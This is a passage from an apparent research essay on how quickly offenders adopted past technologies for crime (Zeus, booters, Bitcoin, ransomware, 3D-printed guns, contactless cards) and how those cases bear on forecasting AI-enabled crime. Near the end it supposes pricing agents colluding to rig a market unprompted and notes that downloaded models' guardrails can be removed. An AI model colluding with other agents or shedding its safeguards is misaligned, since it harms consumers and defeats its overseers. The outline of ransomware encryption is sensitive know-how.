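The clearest example of the change is Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts. Its history, with that of the botnets, suggests the following sequence:

1. A skilled offender builds a tool. Few other people could have done so.
2. The builder sells copies. Zeus went on sale in 2007 for several thousand dollars. Buyers no longer had to write the program, but they still had to adapt it to each bank, infect victims' computers and collect the money.
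3. The software loses its value. Someone leaked the source code of Zeus in 2011, and offenders stopped paying for what they could get free.
4. People sell the remaining work. Offenders with moderate skills began to set up and maintain Zeus for others in return for a monthly fee, four years after it first went on sale.

Botnet owners reached the last step without a leak. They had more hijacked computers than they needed, so they rented out the spare capacity.

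Collier and colleagues compare using a bought tool to picking a lock with a pick somebody else made, which still takes some practice. Someone who buys a service instead needs no technical skill. Van Wegberg describes the result as a series of make-or-buy decisions, in which an offender can hire a specialist for each part of the crime.

Around 2011, criminals who infected computers to order charged only about $130 per thousand machines in the United States and as little as $3 per thousand in China. Twelve of the world's twenty leading families of malicious software spread this way. Yet Anderson and colleagues put the suppliers' total income at only about $2.5 million a year, too little to include in their summary of costs. They thought the wider market in criminal services had nevertheless enabled significant growth in other crimes. A forecaster who judged a criminal service by its sales would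 therefore have badly underestimated its importance.

### The work that remained

Collier and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who ran booters and found that they spent most of their time on tedious upkeep. They rented servers, replaced the ones that hosting companies shut down, switched between payment accounts and helped customers who could not work the website. Forum moderators read through hundreds of posts and complaints, often for about $20 a month or for nothing. This work earned little respect among hackers, and customers noticed it only when it went wrong. One operator lost all motivation after almost a year and left.

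The interviewees had answered adverts on booters' websites and chat channels, so their experience is better evidence about running a service than about cybercrime in general. The forum posts suggest, though, that other criminal services rely on similarly tedious work.

Collier and colleagues give two reasons why people who sold automated attacks did so much by hand. Many operators could buy technology but did not understand it well enough to automate their own administration. They also depended on legitimate hosting and payment companies, which kept throwing them out, so they repeatedly had to set up again elsewhere. Competent people willing to do this were scarce, so smaller booters often resold the capacity of larger ones. One operator said that 70% of the service's attack power came from other sites. As a result, a few bored administrators could disrupt much of the market by quitting,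 and Collier and colleagues suggest that police should try to make the job more boring.

### What the cost studies found

If automation and services had transformed online crime, the change should be visible in losses. Anderson and colleagues wrote their 2012 study for the UK Ministry of Defence after a government-backed report estimated the country's losses at £27 billion a year, a figure that was widely disbelieved. They sorted crimes by how much the internet had changed them. Old frauds that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, while new crimes that depended on computers, such as fake antivirus software, cost tens of cents.

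Payment card fraud, which the internet had changed substantially, fell in between. Such frauds cost "a few" dollars a head according to the study's abstract and "a few tens" according to its conclusion, probably because the two count different losses. In the study's British figures, direct card losses come to about $7 a head, and sales and savings lost because people feared fraud add about $37.

Six of the eight authors took part in a second study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). In the seven years between the two studies, smartphones replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services moved to the cloud, but the costs per head were still in the hundreds of dollars, tens of dollars and tens of cents. Victim surveys had by then confirmed the team's earlier guess that about half of all property crime was online.

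The mix of crimes had changed more. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a post about the results on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that ransomware and frauds that trick people or companies into sending a payment were growing problems, while sales of counterfeit medicines and pirated software, music and video had fallen. More recently, the Australian Institute of Criminology's survey report *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) reports that cybercrime fell overall while fraud and scams increased.

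The two studies are good evidence against an explosion in losses between 2012 and 2019, but they are not precise enough to rule out a doubling. In 2012 the team was confident of its orders of magnitude, and often of its figures to within a factor of two, but not much beyond that. Payment fraud more than doubled between the studies, growing by at least 10% a year, and was still counted as part of the same overall picture. It fell slightly as a share of all payments, much as phone cloners had taken a steady share of a growing industry's revenue.

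### What automation removed, and how long it took

The lags below are approximate, and each starts from the date in the second column.

| Case | Start | Lag | Work that technology removed | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee fraud by email | Mid-1990s | Routine: about 5 years | Printing and posting letters | Persuading victims, collecting money |
| Phishing | January 1995 | Repeated use: under 1 year; sale: about 10 years; routine: at most 12 years | Sending messages, building fake websites | Getting money out of accounts |
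| Attacks by hijacked computers | February 2000 | Rental: about 5 years; booters: at most 13 years | Assembling and directing the computers | Hosting, payments, customer support |
| Zeus | 2007 | Sale: immediate; sale as a service: 4 years | Capturing bank details | Adapting the program, moving the money |

Offenders took up automation within months when it was free and the reward was an AOL account. When they wanted money, automation took about five to twelve years to become routine, and collecting the proceeds was often the bottleneck. In van Wegberg's account of a typical bank theft, software infects the victim's computer and takes over the account, but the money then goes to "money mules", people who lend thieves their accounts and withdraw the cash from an ATM. According to the FBI, one group that used the Zeus malware tried to steal $220 million and got $70 million.

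The same bottleneck led Anderson and colleagues, who were among the best-informed people in the field, to misjudge extortion. They left it out of their 2012 estimates partly because they had no reliable figures. They also thought it was hard to get away with, since the victim can help the police follow the payment. By 2019 the team listed ransomware as a new crime, because extortionists had begun to collect their money in cryptocurrency.

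## Dating how offenders took up cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to catch on, started running in January 2009. It lets people pay each other over the internet without a bank. A network of computers keeps a public ledger that records every payment and identifies users only by strings of characters called addresses. Few technologies give a forecaster better dates, because Bitcoin has an exact starting point and the criminal payments are still on the ledger for anyone who can work out which addresses belonged to offenders.

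Even so, Bitcoin has no single adoption lag, because offenders took it up for different crimes at very different times.

| Criminal use | Evidence | Lag from January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling drugs online | The Silk Road market opened in February 2011 | 25 months |
| Large-scale ransomware | CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013 | 56 months |
| Laundering by conventional organised crime | Absent from Dutch cases selected in 2014/15; British investigators described an established trade in December 2024 | Probably over 5 years, at most 16 |

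January 2009 is arguably too early to start counting. Bitcoins had no market price at first, and Mt. Gox, the first large exchange where people could trade them for ordinary money, opened only in July 2010. If we count from then, the first two lags shrink to 7 and 38 months, but the 31-month gap between them stays the same and needs explaining.

### Silk Road and its successors

People sold drugs online before Silk Road, but on a small scale and usually through payment services that identified their customers. Silk Road combined Bitcoin with Tor, software that hides the location of a website and its visitors. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) explains that the site sold nothing itself. Silk Road held each buyer's payment until the goods arrived and published reviews of sellers, much as the forums for stolen card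 numbers had done.

Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, estimated sales at about $1.2 million a month in 2012, or $40,000 a day. By the summer of 2013, they had reached about $300,000 a day. These figures come from customer reviews, which many of the markets made compulsory. Soska and Christin repeatedly copied the sites and counted each review as the sale of one item at its listed price. They discarded some absurd prices, because sellers who ran out of stock often raised the price, sometimes to millions of dollars, to deter buyers without losing the reviews. The method seems to work well. One seller's leaked records showed sales of $3,460 on a day for which the estimate was $3,408.

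Police closed Silk Road in October 2013 and arrested its operator. Sellers moved to rival sites, and within about a month former staff, including undercover agents, had opened Silk Road 2.0. By late January 2014, total sales across all the markets were far higher than before the closure. Police shut Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets that November. In March 2015, the operators of another market, Evolution, stole their customers' money and disappeared. Total sales peaked at about $650,000 a day and mostly stayed between $300,000 and $500,000.

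The trade probably hadn't reached its ceiling by 2015, though a forecaster fitting an S-curve to these numbers that year could have concluded that it had. A later industry estimate put the markets' combined revenue above $790 million a year, or more than $2 million a day. Unlike phone cloning, the trade outlasted its setbacks, because the police could close only one market at a time.

Of 9,386 sellers in these markets, about 70% never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1% accounted for just over half of all sales. A count of adopters would therefore be a poor measure of the amount of drugs sold.

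### Protections that sellers did not use

Sellers who had adopted Bitcoin and Tor did not necessarily adopt the other precautions available to them. In 2017 Dutch police secretly ran a market called Hansa for a month and then seized its database. van de Laarschot and van Wegberg (2021), in *Risky Business?*, used it to check what 1,733 sellers had actually done:

- All but five had published a PGP key, which lets customers send them encrypted messages.
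- Only 60.5% had turned on two-factor login, an extra check that the site offered.
- Of the 1,081 whose passwords were available, 17% used one that had already leaked from another website.
- At least 10% sent their earnings straight to a mainstream exchange, which police can order to identify a customer.

The last figure is a minimum, because tracing software could identify the service behind only 14% of the payout addresses.

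Encryption keys had spread gradually. Soska and Christin found them on the profiles of two-thirds to three-quarters of sellers on the original Silk Road, and close to 90% of sellers on the two leading markets in early 2015. Customers had reason to want sellers to post keys, because customers could then encrypt the home addresses they sent. Two-factor login mainly protected the seller, so customers had less reason to ask for it.

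About 82% of the most successful drug sellers used two-factor login, compared with 44% of a group who mostly sold digital goods for fraud, so technical skill doesn't explain who took precautions. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg suggest that people who sell digital goods may think they are less likely to get caught. That fits Rogers's view that adoption depends on the advantage people perceive.

### Why ransomware waited for a payment method

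Ransomware is about twenty years older than Bitcoin. In December 1989 a biologist, Joseph Popp, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks that supposedly contained information about AIDS. After about 90 restarts, a hidden program scrambled the computer's file names and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama.

Almost every step of this crime script was weak. Posting disks was slow and expensive. The program locked and unlocked files with the same key, so specialists could study a copy and write a free tool to recover the files. Payment by post was also slow, and it gave investigators an address. Police soon arrested Popp, though a British court found him unfit to stand trial.

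The cryptographers Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how an extortionist could fix the encryption:

1. The attacker creates a pair of keys and puts only the public one in the program. The public key can lock data but cannot unlock it.
2. On the victim's computer, the program generates a fresh random key and uses it to scramble the files. It then locks that random key with the public key and erases the original.
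3. The victim sends the locked key to the attacker along with the ransom. The attacker unlocks it with the private key, which has never left their possession, and sends it back.

Studying the program no longer helps, because it doesn't contain the private key. By the early 2000s, email and botnets had also solved the problem of delivery, so the remaining obstacle was getting paid.

Extortionists tried other payment methods before Bitcoin. In the mid-2000s some used online payment companies, but authorities could shut these down, as the United States did with Liberty Reserve in May 2013. Around 2012, gangs locked people's screens with fake police notices and collected the fines in prepaid vouchers, which victims could buy in shops. Vouchers worked for a few hundred dollars at a time, but the gangs usually had to resell them at a discount.

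CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined the kind of encryption that Young and Yung had described with distribution partly through a botnet built on Zeus. It typically demanded about $300, payable in bitcoin or vouchers. Estimates of its takings differ almost ninetyfold. The US Justice Department cited an estimate of more than $27 million in the first two months, while *Behind Closed Doors* (Liao et al., 2016) traced only about $310,000 on the Bitcoin ledger over nearly five months. The paper presents its figure as a lower bound, and the figure excludes voucher payments.

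Bitcoin was not strictly necessary for CryptoLocker, because victims could also pay by voucher, but it became much more important as ransoms grew. From about 2015, developers rented out ransomware for a share of the proceeds, as other sellers of cybercrime-as-a-service had done with their own tools. Attackers increasingly targeted whole organisations, and a Los Angeles hospital paid about $17,000 in February 2016. In late 2019 gangs began copying files before locking them, so they could also threaten to publish them. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. Vouchers would probably have been impractical for a payment that large. However, Bitcoin's public ledger also allowed investigators to trace the payment, and they recovered most of the bitcoins the next month.

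The wave of ransomware came seventeen years after Young and Yung's 1996 paper. A forecaster who read the paper that year and considered only what the software could do might have expected it within a few years. By writing out the whole crime script, the forecaster would have seen that extortionists still had no good way to collect the money, and would have watched for new payment systems.

The most likely reason for the remaining gap, the 31 months between Silk Road and CryptoLocker, is that different people had to learn to use Bitcoin. Silk Road's customers wanted drugs and were willing to learn how to use it. An extortionist needed ordinary computer owners, many of whom had never heard of Bitcoin, to find an exchange and buy some within days.

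### Organised crime and cash

Conventional criminal groups had less reason to switch to cryptocurrency. Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Money talks money laundering choices of organized crime offenders*, studied police files from 30 large Dutch investigations, including wiretaps, interrogations and financial records. Twenty-three of the investigations involved traditional crimes such as drug smuggling and human trafficking. None of those 23 files showed any use of cryptocurrency, and only one showed use of prepaid cards. The offenders hid cash, carried it abroad, spent it, or disguised it as loans and business profits.

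Kruisbergen and colleagues selected their cases in 2014 and 2015, so this finding covers roughly Bitcoin's first five years and isn't evidence of how offenders used cryptocurrency in 2019. They also accept that the police may have missed some cryptocurrency.

Even offenders who earned their money online wanted cash. In one of the Dutch cases, people exchanged customers' bitcoins for banknotes in hamburger and coffee chains with Wi-Fi. They charged a 7% commission, far more than a regular exchange, and had a turnover of millions of euros. In another case, thieves who had emptied bank accounts with malicious software bought bitcoins with part of the money and used a mixing service to obscure the link between sender and recipient. Police seized more than €300,000 in cash from them.

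A drug gang that earns cash gains little from Bitcoin if it can also spend cash. The Dutch offenders easily found car dealers, landlords and travel agents who accepted large sums without asking questions. Moving cash across borders was harder. Kruisbergen and colleagues cite an estimate that smuggling it cost cocaine traders 10% to 17% of the amount, so one would expect cryptocurrency to catch on for this purpose.

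In December 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency announced that it had disrupted Russian-speaking networks that collected cash from drug gangs and exchanged it for cryptocurrency. The trade was already well established by then, so the gangs took at most sixteen years to adopt cryptocurrency. They did not have to master the technology, because specialist launderers sold it to them as a service.

Nobody knows how common this is. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimates that offenders laundered more than $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Another tracing company's report, TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), gives over $103 billion for Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks, up from about $123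 million in 2020. The two companies evidently count different things. Many of these networks' customers are online fraudsters and hackers, so neither figure measures how far conventional gangs have moved away from cash.

### What share of cryptocurrency use is criminal?

Published estimates of the criminal share of cryptocurrency activity range from under 1% to nearly half. *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019), which covers Bitcoin up to 2017, gives the highest estimate. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) puts Bitcoin's criminal share below 3%, even with gambling included. Chainalysis puts the share for cryptocurrency as a whole below 1%, according to *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026).

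| Source | Criminal share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | 46% | Number of Bitcoin transactions |
| Foley and colleagues | 26% | Bitcoin users |
| Foley and colleagues | 23% | Dollar value of Bitcoin transactions |
| Makarov and Schoar | Under 3% | Value of Bitcoin transactions, after removing technical transfers |
| TRM Labs, 2025 | 2.7% | Money leaving exchanges and similar businesses |
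| TRM Labs, 2025 | 1.2% | Value of transactions that it can attribute |
| Chainalysis, 2025, in Garcia | Under 1% | Value of all cryptocurrency transactions |

Much of the gap comes from the denominator. Foley and colleagues get a criminal share of 46% or 23% from the same data, depending on whether they count transactions or dollars, because criminal payments tended to be smaller than legal ones. Makarov and Schoar found that about 75% of meaningful Bitcoin volume involved exchanges and other trading businesses. An investor who moves $1 million from one exchange to another and back adds $2 million to the total without buying anything. Leaving out that 75% raises a criminal share of 3% to 12%.

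The numerators differ too. Foley and colleagues started with users known to be involved in illegal trade, then inferred which other users were involved from their trading partners and behaviour. The tracing companies mostly count addresses they have already linked to offenders, so they miss unidentified ones. The estimates also cover different years, and Foley and colleagues found that the criminal share fell as Bitcoin attracted more mainstream interest.

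The illicit share can therefore fall while crime rises. In TRM's figures, the share halved from 2.4% in 2023 to 1.2% in 2025, while the illicit total more than doubled, from $73.3 billion to $158 billion. These figures imply that the denominator grew from about $3 trillion to about $13 trillion. Forecasters interested in harm should use the dollar totals, but those interested in how many people have adopted the technology for crime need the share of users, which the companies' headline figures don't give.

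### Illicit volumes in 2025 and 2026

The dollar totals can also mislead, because a single token can make up a large share of them. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) put illicit receipts for 2025 at $154 billion or more, up 162% in a year. TRM's total was $158 billion, and both figures are records. But $72 billion of TRM's total passed through A7A5, a token tied to the Russian rouble that Russian businesses use to trade under sanctions. Without it, the total would be $86 billion, almost exactly what TRM reports for 2021. Sales on online drug markets and similar sites grew by 20% in 2025, and thefts by hackers grew by 31%.

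Government decisions also account for some of the increase. When a government sanctions a large payment network, the tracing companies start counting its transactions as illicit, even if its customers are doing nothing new. TRM attributes much of the rise in sanctions-related volume to new sanctions of this kind and to better identification of addresses.

Better identification also changes the totals for past years:

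| Year | Chainalysis' first estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion |
| 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion |

The first estimates of illicit cryptocurrency volume for 2023 and 2024 were both later revised upward. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* showed a fall from $46.1 billion in 2023 to $40.9 billion in 2024, but the 2023 figure had already been revised and the 2024 figure was a first estimate. The first estimate for 2024 was 69% higher than the first estimate for 2023. Torpey notes in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* that the 2024 figure had grown to $57.2 billion by the next year's report, which eliminated the apparent fall. The 2025 total will probably grow as well.

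The totals don't show when conventional organised crime took up cryptocurrency. TRM leaves out the proceeds of crimes that began in ordinary money, because they can rarely be identified from the ledger alone. Transparency International U.S. (2026) advises treating both companies' totals as "directional rather than definitive", which seems right.

According to BeInCrypto, Bitcoin's share of illicit transactions fell from roughly 70% in 2020 to about 7% in 2025, while the share of stablecoins rose from 15% to 84%. A stablecoin is a token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Offenders like stablecoins, as other users do, because their value is steady and they are easy to send abroad, but the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it.

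Nobody has yet published a full-year total for 2026, but one theft will account for much of it. On 29 October hackers took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, more than twice what TRM counted for all the hacks of 2025. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group and describes how the group tried to keep the money. Billions of dollars of it were in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, so the hackers hurried to swap some for ether, which no company can freeze. In just under 20 minutes they turned $325 million of stablecoins into $285 million of ether, a loss of 12%. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began.

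## Choosing comparison cases, including technologies offenders ignored

The telephone, internet and cryptocurrency cases share a weakness because offenders adopted the technology in nearly all of them. Police files and newspapers record crimes that happened, so they omit the crimes that a technology made possible but nobody committed. A forecaster who collects famous cases can therefore learn how quickly offenders adopt a technology when they do use it, but not how often they ignore one.

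Studying only the technologies that offenders adopted can greatly overstate how often adoption happens. In a hypothetical example, 100 technologies that could help offenders become cheap over several decades. Offenders bring 15 into routine use within ten years and 10 more slowly, and they ignore the other 75. A researcher working from court records would find only the 25 and conclude that 60% of such technologies become routine within ten years, when the true share is 15%.

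Records of the crimes that did happen are also skewed. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that reports describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and they explain how incentives lead people to misrepresent very ordinary events. For instance, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was highly skilled. A list of cases built from such reports will attribute crimes to advanced tools even when offenders could have committed them with simple ones.

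One remedy is to start from technologies instead of crimes. A researcher could list the technologies that police and journalists once warned about, then find out what happened to each. Old warnings are easy to find, but they have their own bias towards dramatic crimes. For example, probably few people warned that gamers would pay to knock each other offline.

### Printed guns

In 2013 an American gun enthusiast demonstrated the Liberator, a pistol made mostly of 3D-printed plastic parts, and put the design files online. People feared that anyone with a 3D printer could now make an untraceable gun, even in countries where guns are hard to buy. Nine years later Europol, the European Union's police agency, still called printed weapons a "current and future threat", according to Al Arabiya's *Europol sounds alarm over 3D-printed weapons* (2022).

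Cases involving 3D-printed guns stayed rare for years. The trade website 3DPrint.com found one arrest in 2013 and 108 in the first half of 2023 (*3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022*). The British police who made the 2013 arrest soon admitted that the parts they had seized might not belong to a gun. *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns* reports a sharp increase from 2021, when Dutch police found printed guns or parts in 14 investigations, though the most common models were unreliable. *3D Printed Guns in Europe* gives three British seizures in 2021 and 17 in a later count. Repeated use therefore took perhaps eight years to develop. Prothom Alo's *Europe's police keep wary eye on threat from 3D-printed guns* called fears of a society awash with printed guns far-fetched.

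"Ghost guns", which are untraceable homemade firearms, remain a small share of the guns seized in New York despite rapid growth. Police there seized 10 in 2020 and 293 in 2025, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). They had seized another 199 by 10 August 2026, about 6% of all the guns they had taken that year. The share that were printed must be lower, because the count includes guns assembled from parts bought online. Ghost gun seizures are also down from 304 by the same date in 2024. The police credit enforcement, lawsuits and new shipping laws for the decline, but say that printed guns are still increasing.

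New Zealand may be further along. News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) reports that police there seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts in one week of October 2026. The count of parts doesn't show how many working guns offenders had. That same week, officers raided an address in Kaiapoi and found five printers, 50 printed receivers (the frame that holds a gun's working parts), 12 barrels and only five fully working printed guns. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) notes that the unfinished guns might have worked later, and describes a profit-seeking syndicate. If that is right, offenders there have begun selling printed guns, 13 years after the first design.

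Even offenders who can print guns may prefer other kinds. In November 2026 a court in Bristol jailed a man who had converted guns in his family's garage and sold them to other criminals. He had printed one sub-machine gun but bought 35 blank-firing guns and three antiques, according to the National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed*.

### Contactless cards

Offenders neglected another feared method for longer. British banks introduced contactless payment cards in 2007, and people worried that thieves would walk through crowds with a card reader and charge the cards in strangers' pockets. Contactless theft was technically possible. In 2015 the consumer group Which? read card details with cheap equipment and used them to order a £3,000 television. Yet at the end of the decade the banks' trade body still had no record of contactless fraud on a card the owner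 still had. Thieves did make contactless payments, but with stolen cards.

This is probably because a thief with a card reader also needs a merchant account to receive the money. A bank opens that account in somebody's name and can freeze it, and each payment was capped at £30 at the time. Since about 2023 some offenders have got round this with a different kind of contactless fraud from the one people feared. They trick victims into holding a card against their own phone, where a malicious app relays the signal to an accomplice at a shop or cash machine.

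A forecaster should record technologies that have not reached routine criminal use as "more than 13 years" or "more than 12 years", rather than drop them for lacking an end date. Five of the earlier cases have a dated lag to routine use: about 5 years for advance-fee fraud by email, 8 for automatic calling, at most 12 for phone cloning and for phishing, and about 20 for telemarketing fraud. Four of the five, or 80%, took 12 years or less. Adding the two undated cases, printed guns and pocket skimming, lowers the share to four of seven, or 57%. The 57% isn't a good estimate either, since it depends on how hard one looks for neglected technologies, but the drop shows how much the share depends on which cases are included.

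### What lets a crime grow

Technologies that offenders ignored are more useful as comparison cases if a forecaster can tell why offenders ignored them. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats online offenders as entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a crime into six parts. The table applies these parts to ransomware, which offenders adopted on a large scale, and to 3D-printed guns.

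| Part | Meaning | Ransomware | Printed guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before anyone can start | Encryption, email, botnets and a way to be paid | Cheap printers and free designs |
| Barriers to entry | What a newcomer has to learn, buy or risk | High, until developers rented out the software | Practice at printing and assembly; in many countries, prison for having one gun |
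| Paths to scale | How one crime becomes thousands | Copies are free, and partners find the victims | Designs are free to copy, but someone must make and deliver every gun |
| Bottlenecks | The step that holds everything up | Collecting the ransom, before cryptocurrency | Probably barrels, ammunition and reliability |
| Weak defenders | Why the people who could stop it don't | Gangs work from abroad, and each victim decides alone whether to pay | Defenders are fairly strong, because police give guns priority |
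| Saturation | What finally stops growth | Running out of victims who will pay | Most offenders need only a gun or two |

Printed guns met the preconditions early, so an analyst who considered only that part of the table would have forecast widespread criminal use. Printed guns were weakest on scale. A ransomware developer can supply a hundred partners as easily as one, whereas the Kaiapoi group had five printers but only five working printed guns.

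A Light Blue Touchpaper post about the framework lists competition from other criminals, alongside motivated defenders, among the things that hold a crime back. Printed guns compete with converted or smuggled guns, which are often better. Pocket skimming competed with simply stealing the card, which did not require a merchant account.

As the same post stresses, offenders have no outside investors, so they have to pay for new tools out of their profits. This gives them a strong reason to use products that others have already paid to develop.

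Anderson and colleagues claim only that their approach may help to predict new crimes. That caution is sensible, because anyone who already knows the outcome of a case can fill in the table to match. The framework also includes no dates, so a forecaster could not have used it in 1996 to work out how long extortionists would wait for a good payment method. A fairer test would be to fill in the table for several new technologies now and score it, unchanged, in five years.

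### Judging similarity to AI

No past case resembles AI in every respect. Six features affect which cases are best to compare with a particular use of AI.

| Feature | AI models | A similar case | A contrasting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free, or a modest monthly fee | Email | Phone-cloning boxes at $1,000 |
| Skill needed | Users give instructions in plain language, though hard attacks may take more | Booters | Zeus, as first sold |
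| Reuse of a lawful product | Usually | Mobile phones | Phishing kits |
| A provider who can refuse service | Yes, for models that companies run | AOL accounts | Bitcoin |
| Freely downloadable versions | Yes, for some models | AOHell | Caller-ID |
| Step of the crime it helps | Depends on the crime | Whichever case changed the same step | |

A lawful product saves offenders the cost of development and is hard to ban because millions of other people rely on it. Offenders have less reason to adopt a product if its provider can refuse them service. AOL could disconnect a phisher within minutes, and AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests and close accounts that break the rules. But AOL could not recall AOHell once people had copies. Nobody can recall a downloaded AI model either, and a skilled user can often remove its guardrails.

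AI is available both as a service that companies sell and as downloadable models, so when to start counting the adoption lag depends on how well guardrails work. If they work well, the count should start when a downloadable model gains the ability, and otherwise when the first company sells it. Guardrails probably won't block many requests for a polite email about an overdue invoice, because honest businesses send the same email.

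Simply adding up the features would be a mistake. Printed guns do well on four of the first five: printers are cheap and lawful, the designs are free to download, and no provider stands between the user and the printer. (Kriegstein reports that a New York prosecutor asked a printer manufacturer in 2025 to block common gun parts, and that the governor proposed in January 2026 to require blocking software by law.) Offenders were still slow to adopt them, because the printer helped with a step they could already manage by other means.

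Forecasters should therefore identify which step of the crime the AI would perform before choosing comparison cases. For AI that writes phishing messages, the obvious comparisons are email and AOHell. For AI that helps design a physical weapon, printed guns are a much closer comparison, since someone still has to build the weapon. AI that persuades a victim to pay over the phone is harder to match, because email and automatic diallers left persuasion to people. The nearest precedent may be the sales room, where a fraudster paid others to talk to victims.

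A forecaster should also choose the comparison cases before looking at how long offenders took to adopt each technology. Anyone who remembers that offenders adopted AOHell quickly and printed guns slowly can forecast fast or slow uptake of AI by choosing the case that fits. This would be harder to do if two people scored the technologies' features separately and wrote down their reasons.

### Does AI have any precedent?

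Criminologists had a similar argument about the internet. Grabosky's 2001 article, *Virtual Criminality: Old Wine in New Bottles?*, held that online crime was basically familiar crime committed through a new medium. He argued that computer criminals had familiar motives, including greed, lust, revenge, and a desire for adventure and power, and that predators used chat rooms as they had used bus stops and school playgrounds.

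Wanda Capeller took the opposite view. According to Norrie's *Dialogue and Debate*, which introduces her article, she claims that the internet creates new forms of crime and that criminology needs a new framework to explain them. Cano Paños takes a middle position in the preface to *Criminalidad virtual* (2019), a Spanish translation of Grabosky's article. Crime still requires an offender, a target and the absence of a guardian, but these come together differently online because distance hardly matters and victims are more exposed.

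Grabosky's view has held up well on the kinds of crime people commit, which still include fraud, theft and extortion. But a forecaster mostly needs to know how much crime to expect and how soon, and Grabosky conceded a good deal on those questions by allowing that the new technology's efficiency might be unprecedented. Someone could accept the whole argument about motives and still think that old adoption lags are useless for AI.

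Capeller's side also had a strong case, and the internet did change crime. Yet offenders who wanted money still took about five to twelve years to make new online methods routine. The past was still of some use for forecasting when people said "this time is different" before. That should make a forecaster slower to believe the claim about AI, although it can't show that the claim is false.

There are three serious reasons to think AI is different from earlier technologies. It can replace skilled labour, it can carry out a series of steps by itself, and it improves within months.

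The point about labour seems to change the choice of cases more than it undermines the method. Older tools mostly took over repetitive work, so they are poor guides to a machine that can write software or hold a conversation. But offenders have long bought skilled labour from each other. Booter services let people with no technical ability attack websites, and specialist launderers moved drug gangs' cash into cryptocurrency. These cases show what happens when offenders suddenly have access to an expert. Offenders' own forum posts are some of the best evidence of how closely AI resembles such an expert.

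AI agents are more troublesome. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool, because AI agents increasingly interact with each other and theories built for humans may not explain the results. The paper borrows a distinction between crimes *with* AI, crimes *against* AI and crimes *by* AI. A crime by AI might be two companies' pricing agents learning to rig a market together without being told to.

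The objection is entirely right about crimes by AI, and the method should not be extended to them. No offender decided to adopt anything, so there is no date of uptake to establish, and the history of phone cloners and phishers is no guide. A forecast of such crimes needs evidence about how AI systems behave.

An agent that works for an offender is different, because the offender still has to find it, trust it and make money with it. But it can take over more steps than earlier technologies could. Past cases remain informative as long as at least one of the old bottlenecks remains. If an agent could do every step well, including collecting the money, a forecaster would learn very little from past cases.

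Speed is the easiest of the three to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued for five years, the time fraudsters took to make email routine, the length would grow about 100,000-fold. No earlier technology in the record changed nearly that much while offenders were still adopting it.

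The doubling time looks fairly reliable as a description of the tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. That still allows growth of about eightfold to thirteenfold a year. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The available data also could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

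It is more doubtful that the tests represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures on work inside OpenAI and Google. When the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about a year and a half of progress at METR's pace, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

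For crime, the right measure depends on the consequences of failure. A fraudster who contacts thousands of people can still use a tool that fails half the time or more. Someone breaking into a bank's network may get only one attempt before the defenders notice, so Naam's stricter standard is closer to what that offender needs.

Even if METR's pace holds everywhere, adoption lags may not shrink in proportion. A lag includes both the wait for the technology to become good enough and the wait for everything else, such as payment systems, trustworthy partners and victims within reach. In a hypothetical eight-year lag, the technology might account for three years and everything else for five. If the technology improves ten times as fast, the three years become about four months, but the total only falls to 5.3 years. Ransomware is the extreme case, since its encryption was ready long before its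 payment method.

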